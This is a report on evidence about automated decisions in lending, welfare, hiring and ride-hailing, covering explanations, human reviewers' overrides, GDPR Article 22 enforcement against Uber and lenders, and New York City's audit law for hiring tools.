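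McBurnett and colleagues go further, reporting that Equifax's constrained networks predict better than unconstrained ones on later data, even though the unconstrained networks fit the original data more closely. This is plausible, but Equifax was testing a product it sells, and other lenders would need to repeat the comparison on their own customers.

### Do people understand and use explanations?

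The largest recent experiment found that fuller explanations made people more confident and less accurate. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how 8,860 adults judged five invented credit decisions, two of them right and three wrong. They chose whether to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

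The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. The third added averages and data sources to those factors, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows the result for the simplest type and how far the other three differed from it, in percentage points.

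| | All available data | Factors used | Factors plus averages and sources | The same plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on a single factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that relevant data were ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging an error | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

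In one case, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. People who saw the exact rule were much less likely to object. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. The extra detail may also have made errors harder to notice.

Participants who saw the fuller explanations were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to know which factor mattered most. So an explanation can improve people's scores on a comprehension test and still make them worse at contesting a bad decision.

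Every group in the experiment got some explanation, so the results cannot show whether any explanation was worse than none. In the last two types of error, the decision was "wrong" only because the researchers' model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments, and participants could not check that prediction. Participants were also judging invented people, whereas someone who has just been refused a mortgage might read the letter more carefully, or be too upset to read it.

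There is less evidence on counterfactuals. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants tended to understand the information on the screen less well when it included counterfactuals, although six of them called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. The participants were making lending decisions with an AI system's help, not contesting a refusal of their own.

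None of these experiments followed real applicants to find out whether they corrected an error, changed their finances or got a loan later. An incomplete explanation could waste their time and money. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, warns that an applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again. It recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions list every reason or at least mention that there are others. A lender could add a sentence mentioning other reasons to a refusal letter without changing its model.

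## Did human reviewers change automated decisions?

Human reviewers changed some automated results, and in one American county they also caught some of the software's mistakes. There is much less evidence that European law put reviewers in place. In the public-sector cases that researchers and courts have examined most closely, the clerks, advisers and judges already had their jobs when the software was introduced.

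### Did firms add reviewers because of Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR might lead a firm to have people make its decisions, or to offer a review to anyone who asks. A researcher could measure either response by comparing the number of reviewers, and the cases each handled, before and after May 2018. Li and colleagues found no such study in their review.

The other evidence is indirect. Uber and some insurers have said that people take part in their decisions, so firms know that involving a human has legal value. But these statements don't show that any firm hired reviewers or gave existing ones more power.

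Firms also have commercial reasons to employ reviewers. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined how people and software share lending decisions and found that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases. A bank that sends unclear applications to a loan officer may have done so long before the GDPR.

People probably seldom request human review of an automated decision, because few even ask a company what it does with their data, and contesting a decision takes more effort.

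Public agencies have left better records than firms. The table shows which of the main cases fell under a European rule on automated decisions. The American cases are analogies, because no such rule applied to them.

| System | Who could depart from the result | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling of unemployed people, 2014–2019 | Job centre clerks | The EU's 1995 directive, then Article 22 from May 2018 |
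| Austrian scoring of job seekers, piloted from 2018 | Employment advisers | Article 22 case; a court found in 2025 that the system complied |
| US pretrial risk scores | Judges | Outside EU law; analogy |
| Child-welfare risk scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Hotline workers, some with a supervisor's approval | Outside EU law; analogy |

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. Nationwide, 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, according to HIIG.

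The questions sounded open, but the software accepted only fixed answers. For example, it offered 22 possible replies to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who had to fit a person's account into one of them could affect the profile before the software calculated anything, and an override rate does not count this influence.

People who disagreed with their profile had no way to appeal and depended on the clerk to notice a mistake. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the tool shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, called for a way to appeal.

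Clerks seem to have changed very few profiles. The figure usually quoted is less than 1 in 100, but it should be treated with caution, and it doesn't measure how many of the profiles they left unchanged were wrong. The system ended in 2019 after a successful human rights challenge.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, and 80 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers who reverse 1 per cent of the refusals correct at most ten of these errors, or one in eight, and leave at least 70 in place. The table compares these reviewers with other hypothetical ones.

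| Reviewers | Refusals reversed | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals reversed | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 1%, always rightly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Reverse 1%, at random | 10 | about 1 | about 9 | about 88 |
| Reverse 10%, rightly half the time | 100 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Reverse 8%, always rightly | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers who reverse 10 per cent leave as many wrong results as there were before the review, even though they look the most independent. Fifty of those wrong results are now loans that the bank should not have made. A high override rate therefore shows that reviewers have the power to change results, but not that their changes reduce errors.

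A low reversal rate is also consistent with careful review. If only five of 1,000 refusals were wrong, a reviewer who read every file and made no mistakes would reverse 0.5 per cent. The rate may also fall because developers have used earlier reversals to fix the model, or because the software now passes all unclear cases to staff and decides only the easy ones.

To interpret the rate, the lender needs an estimate of how many refusals were wrong. It could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample again without seeing the software's result. It could also add known errors to the queue and count how many reviewers catch. Few organisations would knowingly show staff false scores about real people, but this happened by accident in Allegheny County.

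### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. Software uses records such as earlier child-welfare contacts, criminal history and use of public benefits to score how likely each child is to be removed from home and to be the subject of another report. It shows the worker the highest score in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still decide against investigating with a supervisor's approval.

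For some time, a technical fault fed the software wrong data, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

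| Score on the worker's screen | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, other cases | around 30% |

Workers rejected the mandatory label in about a third of the cases that carried it, and in 43 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score the software displayed.

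Later events also suggest that the workers were right. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimates, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Acceptance is a better check than a second score from the same model because a social worker had visited the family first, though it doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

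The workers took some account of the software. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases that the model would rate as mandatory, up from 58 per cent. The share of investigated reports that led to services or concerned a family with an open case rose from 37 to 44 per cent. Other changes in the county could explain part of that rise, because the study compares two periods without a control group.

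This is the best evidence here that reviewers can catch a machine's errors, but it has two limits that matter for lending. The fault affected the data, and workers could look up the correct records themselves. They might have done worse if the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct data.

They also corrected overestimated risks much less consistently than underestimated ones, and the correction of overestimates was clear only in the highest band of scores. Wrongful loan refusals usually come from overestimated risk. The Allegheny results are therefore stronger evidence that reviewers catch dangers the software misses than that they protect people it wrongly marks as risky.

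### Judges who depart from the score

Before trial, many American judges see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Supporters expected these scores to reduce the number of people in jail sharply and permanently. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise later studies that found no effect or a much smaller one than supporters expected, largely because judges differed widely in how often they followed the scores' recommendations.

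The judges' overrides could also be unfair. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the gap between black and white defendants' incarceration rates grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Human review changed the outcomes, but some defendants would have been better off if the judge had followed the score.

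In Maryland, people made mistakes when calculating recommended sentences, which created another accidental test. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, were better at noticing when a score was too low. Reviewers seem to have their own sense of which mistake is worse, so an organisation can't assume they will catch both kinds equally well.

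### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The researchers compared both sets of decisions with decisions that people made without AI. They also held interviews and workshops with participants and experts on fair AI.

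The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' choices reflected their own preferences as much with AI as without it.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored" the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the system was fair. These findings can both be true. If overseers followed three in ten recommendations from each system, they would ignore most of the advice and still fail to tell the fair system from the unfair one. Their override rate might well be high, but it would not protect anyone from discrimination.

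Reviewing cases one at a time can reveal individual errors but not systematic bias. A loan officer who opens one woman's file may notice that her income is wrong by checking it against her payslip, but cannot tell from that file that the software refuses women more often than equally creditworthy men. Detecting that requires comparing hundreds of files, which is an auditor's job. The Allegheny workers were looking for errors in individual cases, a task much better suited to a reviewer.

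The participants worked in the right professions and in countries where the GDPR applies, so the results are more relevant to Article 22 than results from students would be. But decisions in an experiment carry lower stakes than real ones, and the participants did not have to answer to a manager or to a customer they had refused.

### Austria's employment algorithm in court

Courts usually have to assess human review without this kind of evidence. The longest dispute concerned AMAS, a statistical model that Austria's Public Employment Service began developing in 2016. AMAS used data such as age, gender, education, health, care responsibilities and previous employment to estimate a job seeker's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

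A person's group affected the help they received. The service planned to focus support on people with medium prospects. Those with low prospects could still get 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. In BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the ministry responsible for labour, the government assured the public that the model only proposed a group and that an adviser always made the decision.

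In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from 1 January 2021, the day advisers were due to be required to use it, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but noted that nobody outside the service could check whether advisers followed them. It also argued that shorter consultations could lead advisers to adopt the calculated value routinely.

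The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It considered the adviser's final say sufficient, and treated the possibility that advisers would copy the score as a separate question about misuse. Three years later, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set that decision aside. It had waited for the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, which came two weeks earlier. The court held that AMAS could itself be an automated decision if the score largely determined a person's group, even though an adviser formally made the final choice.

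The highest court also explained that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but that the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so the highest court sent the case back.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land reports that the court found the advisers' involvement substantive for several reasons. Advisers always interviewed the job seeker first, and were allowed, and sometimes required, to depart from the score. The software could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague in the regional office to check it. Their training covered circumstances that AMAS ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing. The service also monitored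 corrections so that it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the results.

This is a much more demanding standard than a signature on a form, but nearly all of it concerns how the service had designed the review. PPC Land's account contains no override rate. A pilot had run since late 2018, so someone could have counted the advisers' corrections, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service deleted everything connected with AMAS because of the ban, long before the second ruling. The ruling is good evidence of what a court will accept as meaningful review, but weak evidence that advisers changed many classifications.

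The service's victory had little practical effect. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, but the service's head, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive AMAS. He valued the lost work at about €2.5 million.

### Can a review duty make a bad tool acceptable?

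In the Austrian case, the dispute over Article 22 was mainly about the advisers' role and hardly addressed how well AMAS predicted people's job prospects. Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, considers this focus a general weakness of oversight rules. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems.

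He starts with evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often add their own biases. If so, a promise of human oversight falsely reassures the public. It also helps an agency defend a tool that would otherwise look unacceptable, because the agency can say a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on a front-line employee who neither chose the tool nor had any realistic chance of correcting it.

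Green would therefore require the agency, before it uses the tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan.

The Allegheny study is the most direct evidence against Green's claim about what people can do. Trained workers departed from the score more often when it was wrong, even when they had to ask a supervisor. If the county had automated the decision, some children whose scores were too low would have gone without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against full automation and recommend systems that make mistakes easier for people to find.

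The study does not rebut the second half of Green's argument, because an agency could still cite Allegheny's success to justify a system whose reviewers have ten minutes per case and no records to consult. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that relying on reviewers to stop discrimination would be particularly wrong.

However, Green may underestimate the risk of having no review duty. Some agencies would abandon a doubtful tool, but others would use it without human review. Whether the duty does more harm than good depends on how many agencies would do each, and none of the cases here can show that.

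The two sides are closer in practice than they seem. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's proposed AI Act for the German economic research institute ZEW, recommended testing whether human oversight prevents harm in a given use, and said regulators should not rely on it if it fails. Green's proposal would require similar evidence, and the Allegheny study is an example. That study was possible because the county was open about its own technical fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues call such openness uncommon.

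### When review worked

The Allegheny workers had real authority, since they could close a case that the software had labelled mandatory, and supervisors evidently approved many such requests. But needing approval made it harder to disagree with the software than to agree. A bank creates the same imbalance if it makes loan officers justify every reversal but no confirmation. It could instead require a short written reason for both.

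The authority to change a decision is of little use to reviewers who lack the time to examine it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely too much on software. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 refusals takes one person about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. A bank that assigns one employee to the job for two days cannot be reviewing all the files properly, even if its policy requires it.

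Independent information probably made the largest difference in Allegheny. Workers had heard the call and could open the original records, so they could notice when a score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. Austrian advisers were similarly supposed to learn things in the interview that were missing from AMAS's data. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can question the model's conclusion but will rarely discover that the data are false. For a refused loan, calling the applicant might be more useful than reviewing the same data again.

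The evidence on feedback is more mixed. Reviewers need to find out which of their decisions were right, but practice alone may not be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Lenders find out whether an applicant would repay only if they make the loan, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms a refusal never learns of the mistake. A lender could get some of this information by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and tracking their payments. It would lose money on some of those loans, but its reviewers could learn from the results.

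## Was the European ban on solely automated decisions enforced?

Courts and data protection authorities have enforced Article 22, but not often. They have frequently acted against automated systems under other parts of the GDPR. The largest penalty by far came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. Uber had ended the practice years earlier, so the fine cannot have caused Uber to stop. The drivers' complaint, their lawsuits and the investigation all began early enough to have prompted it, but the public record does not show whether they did.

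### The first four years

Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, courts and authorities rarely applied the EU's older rule on automated decisions. Cases then picked up, according to the introduction to the *FPF Report*, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*. The report, published in May 2022 by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is the main survey of these cases. It draws on more than 70 from 18 European countries, the United Kingdom and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Only 19 were court rulings. The rest were decisions, opinions and general guidance from authorities, so the number of organisations penalised is much lower than the total.

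The survey cannot be used to calculate a rate of enforcement for Article 22, partly because authorities sometimes stopped a system without asking whether the article applied. Its chapter *Facial Recognition — Credit Scoring*, which also covers the workplace, gives a rough indication. It describes about 15 findings by courts and authorities, and in three of them an authority found a conflict with the Article 22 prohibition.

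Two of the three concerned plans. Saxony's authority objected to the state chancellery's plan to rank job applicants with software, because the ranking alone would have decided who got an interview. Bulgaria's authority objected to a school's plan to scan faces and check temperatures at its door and to turn away anyone who refused.

Only the Finnish case concerned a system in use. The lender Svea Ekonomi automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. In April 2019 the Finnish authority ordered it to correct this rule, because age alone does not show whether someone can repay a loan, and to explain the logic of its decisions to applicants.

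Most of the other organisations lost on different grounds. Courts in France and Sweden ruled against facial recognition in schools because pupils were not free to refuse consent. Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces in 48 stores to detect two banned people. A court in Bologna found the delivery company Deliveroo's ranking of riders discriminatory because the software treated absence through illness like any other absence. The court reached no conclusion on Article 22.

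Italy's data protection authority separately faulted Deliveroo for failing to check the accuracy of its decisions about riders. In *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, a set of slides on their survey, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) treat this as a failure of the safeguards that Article 22 requires, which would make it a fourth case out of about 15.

In February 2022 the Hungarian authority fined a bank more than €650,000 for using software that analysed recordings of customers' phone calls to detect emotions and put the most upset and impatient customers first in line for a callback. According to the survey's *Conclusion*, the authority decided early on that the software made no direct decision, because its results were only a basis for further action by the bank or its employees, so it did not examine Article 22. It still found that the bank had breached the rules on lawfulness, transparency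 and the right to object, among others, and gave it 60 days to comply.

Authorities have a practical reason to prefer these other rules. A firm charged under Article 22 can point to an employee who took part in the decision, and the authority must then find out what the employee did. An employee's involvement is no defence if the firm had no legal basis for analysing customers' voices.

When authorities found an automated system unlawful, they nearly always ordered the organisation to do something besides paying a fine, such as stopping the practice or deleting data. These orders are better evidence than the fines that enforcement changed systems, although the survey did not cover whether organisations obeyed them.

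### Two German fines over credit cards

German authorities have fined two lenders over credit card refusals. The Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database of fines. The bank's software had refused a customer with a high income and a good credit history. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure, according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. He therefore could not tell which data had counted against him.

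In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case. The company's software had refused people with good credit scores, and nobody at the company had reviewed the refusals. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, applicants who asked for reasons received boilerplate answers.

The database lists Article 15(1)(h), on the logic of automated decisions, and Article 22(3), on safeguards, as the basis for the Berlin fine. It does not list Article 22(1), which contains the prohibition. A bank could therefore meet the authority's objection by explaining its refusals properly, without changing which applicants its software rejected.

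Organisations probably gave vague answers much more often than they were fined for them. In Wulf and Seizov's test, several organisations described their credit checks about as vaguely as those that were fined, although some of these checks may not have led to a solely automated decision.

The count of cases is hard to update. The Enforcement Tracker lists 3,059 fines of all kinds, but it records the articles in the Hamburg case as "Unknown", so a search for Article 22 would miss one of the clearest examples. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* argues that authorities now actively enforce Article 22. Besides the Uber fine and the Wiesbaden order against SCHUFA, it cites an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring and a Berlin court ruling of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks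 before visiting customers' homes.

Four actions in a year are more than the early record suggests, but very few for a rule that applies to every lender, employer and platform in the EU. Authorities rarely impose fines in general. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority did so in 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber faced two challenges over blocked drivers. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, and drivers in France complained to a regulator.

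The Amsterdam case on blocked accounts concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then had to agree before the company closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling.

In March 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that people had taken part in these decisions and denied the drivers information about the algorithm. An Uber spokesperson told Vice that the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement" (Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*). In a parallel case, the court found that Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had made a fully automated decision. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), this was the first time a court had required an organisation to explain the logic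 of such a decision under the GDPR. Many scholars had expected the provision to have no practical effect.

Uber lost another Amsterdam case the following month. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court considered the dismissals of a different group of drivers solely automated, so it ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week. Uber said afterwards that it had not known about the proceedings. The judges had therefore heard only the drivers' side, which makes the ruling weak evidence of how Uber decided to dismiss them.

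On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March 2021 result for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court did not object to two employees making the decision, but Uber had not shown how they influenced it. There was also no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.

The reviewers worked in Kraków, and TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver after a first block and then decided whether to make it permanent (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). It concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

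The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible. The distinction makes sense, but one interview does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the result, and the court did not ask Uber how often its reviewers overrode automated decisions.

The two courts reached opposite results on the same review process mainly because the appeal judges expected Uber to prove what its employees had done. A detailed policy would meet the first court's test even without records.

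### What the drivers learned

The April 2023 rulings also covered requests from six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers for information on how the companies matched passengers with drivers, calculated fares and estimated the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings (Metikoš, 2023). The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the general weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could withhold some details as trade secrets but could not refuse all disclosure on that ground.

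However, the court read Article 15 narrowly and limited this duty to fully automated decisions. Metikoš regrets this because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final choice. Under this reading, the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost the claim to an explanation as well as the claim under Article 22.

The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay two of them €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). A driver without a union or a litigation fund would probably have given up long before then.

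### The fine of August 2026

The French case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of just over 170 Uber drivers. The group added to the complaint in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint concerned what Uber told drivers, how it sent their data outside the EU, and how it blocked their accounts automatically. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and started investigating in April 2021 (Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*).

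The complaint led to three fines. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly, and in July 2024 it fined the company another €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States. The third fine, for automated decisions, is dated 17 August 2026, six years after the complaint. It is the second-largest under the GDPR so far and equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover.

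This last fine covers three kinds of deactivation between 2018 and 2022. Uber temporarily blocked drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also temporarily blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently closed their accounts if their ratings stayed low. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

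This list does not include the permanent closures for fraud that the Amsterdam judges examined. In those cases, employees had at least looked at the file, and the dispute was about how well they had reviewed it. The Dutch authority had a simpler question because it found no reviewer.

It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so Uber would not benefit even if most of the blocked drivers had never objected. The SCHUFA judgment settled that Article 22 is a prohibition, as Mike argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026).

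Uber rejects the decision, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

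That figure covers only one year and one reason, and it excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which may have been far more numerous. The authority has not published its own total. The claim about permanent deactivations contradicts the authority's finding, so a court will have to examine how Uber handled low ratings.

Uber's argument that suspensions were brief could matter more, because a short block may not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The authority considers the effect significant because a blocked driver cannot earn anything through the app. If the judges agree with Uber, much of the case could fail even if the finding on permanent closures stands.

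As of 8 October 2026, Uber had appealed and no court had given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber is also still contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines.

The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR could make similar cases harder to win. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied them to four earlier workplace disputes, including the Amsterdam cases, and Turki (2026) summarises the findings in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Under the proposal, Uber could argue that its contract with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary even if an employee could have decided instead. Companies would also have more grounds to refuse access requests from workers who want evidence for a dispute. The Amsterdam drivers relied on access requests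 to obtain information for their claims. The institute represents trade unions' interests, and the final text may differ from the Commission's proposal.

### What changed at Uber, and when?

The Dutch authority says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber says it stopped them years ago and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions (IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026)). The authority had good reason to check, so the practice has very likely ended.

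What Uber changed is less clear. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), Uber said it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. But Uber told Reuters that it had never automated those decisions. If the statement to Reuters is right, the change affected only temporary blocks.

The date when Uber changed its process is also uncertain. The last incident that the authority examined was in 2022, so Uber had probably changed its process by about then, but there may have been later incidents that the case file doesn't include. The table compares the main legal events with that date.

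| Date | Event | Could it explain a change by the end of 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | French drivers' complaint | Yes |
| March 2021 | Amsterdam court accepts Uber's review of fraud cases | Unlikely, because Uber won on this point |
| April 2021 | Amsterdam court orders Uber to reinstate drivers | Yes |
| April 2021 | Dutch authority starts investigating | Yes |
| April 2023 | Appeal court rejects the review for three drivers | No |
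| August 2026 | Fine of €824,990,000 | No |

The investigation is the most plausible legal cause of Uber's decision to stop automating some deactivations. It concerned the same kinds of deactivation, and the authority could impose a large fine. The reinstatement order covered only a few drivers. The eventual fine came too late to have caused the change, but Uber's lawyers would have known from 2021 that one was possible, and that risk can change a company's behaviour.

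Uber may also have had other reasons for adding reviewers. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed a directive on platform work, with new rules on automated decisions to suspend workers' accounts, so Uber could expect stricter law whatever the outcome of its own case. A ride-hailing company also loses business when it blocks good drivers by mistake. To separate these causes, a researcher would need Uber's internal records of when and why it added reviewers.

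Those records could also show whether the new reviewers made any difference to drivers. The figure of 126 drivers for 2021 would be much more informative alongside figures for 2019 and 2025 and the number of closures that reviewers refused.

The Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the Amsterdam litigation, writes that "drivers now have some due process" (*Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”*). This is consistent with how Uber describes its policies, but the fund has an interest in the success of cases it supported.

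Uber may have stopped automating deactivations while still automating other decisions about drivers. In a Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without meaningful human involvement, and that this still breaches Article 22. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, cites a preliminary estimate that the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. According to the estimate, 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour because of the automated system, and these drivers lost an average of €7,508 a year.

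These are one side's claims and figures. But if the court accepts them, the case will affect far more people than the deactivations did, because Uber's software sets the pay for every ride.

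## Did duties to publish audits and registers change the systems?

Article 22 of the GDPR limits what an organisation may automate. Some newer laws and policies let organisations use automated tools but require them to publish an audit or a description of each one. The best-studied is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software. Some employers published audits because of it, and at least one does not use such software for jobs in the city. Researchers cannot tell whether the law made hiring fairer, mainly because employers decide whether it applies to them.

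### Who has to publish an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 dates from December 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but linked to one. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the duty falls on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool. Software that searches a bank of CVs for people to contact is exempt because those people have not yet applied.

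The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. The department's slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), give the example of an employer whose recruiters choose ten people to interview and whose software then removes those who are not a "good fit". That employer needs an audit, but one that gives the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them has to publish anything.

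The audit must be less than a year old whenever the employer uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. The employer must post a summary on its careers page with the number of applicants and the results for each group.

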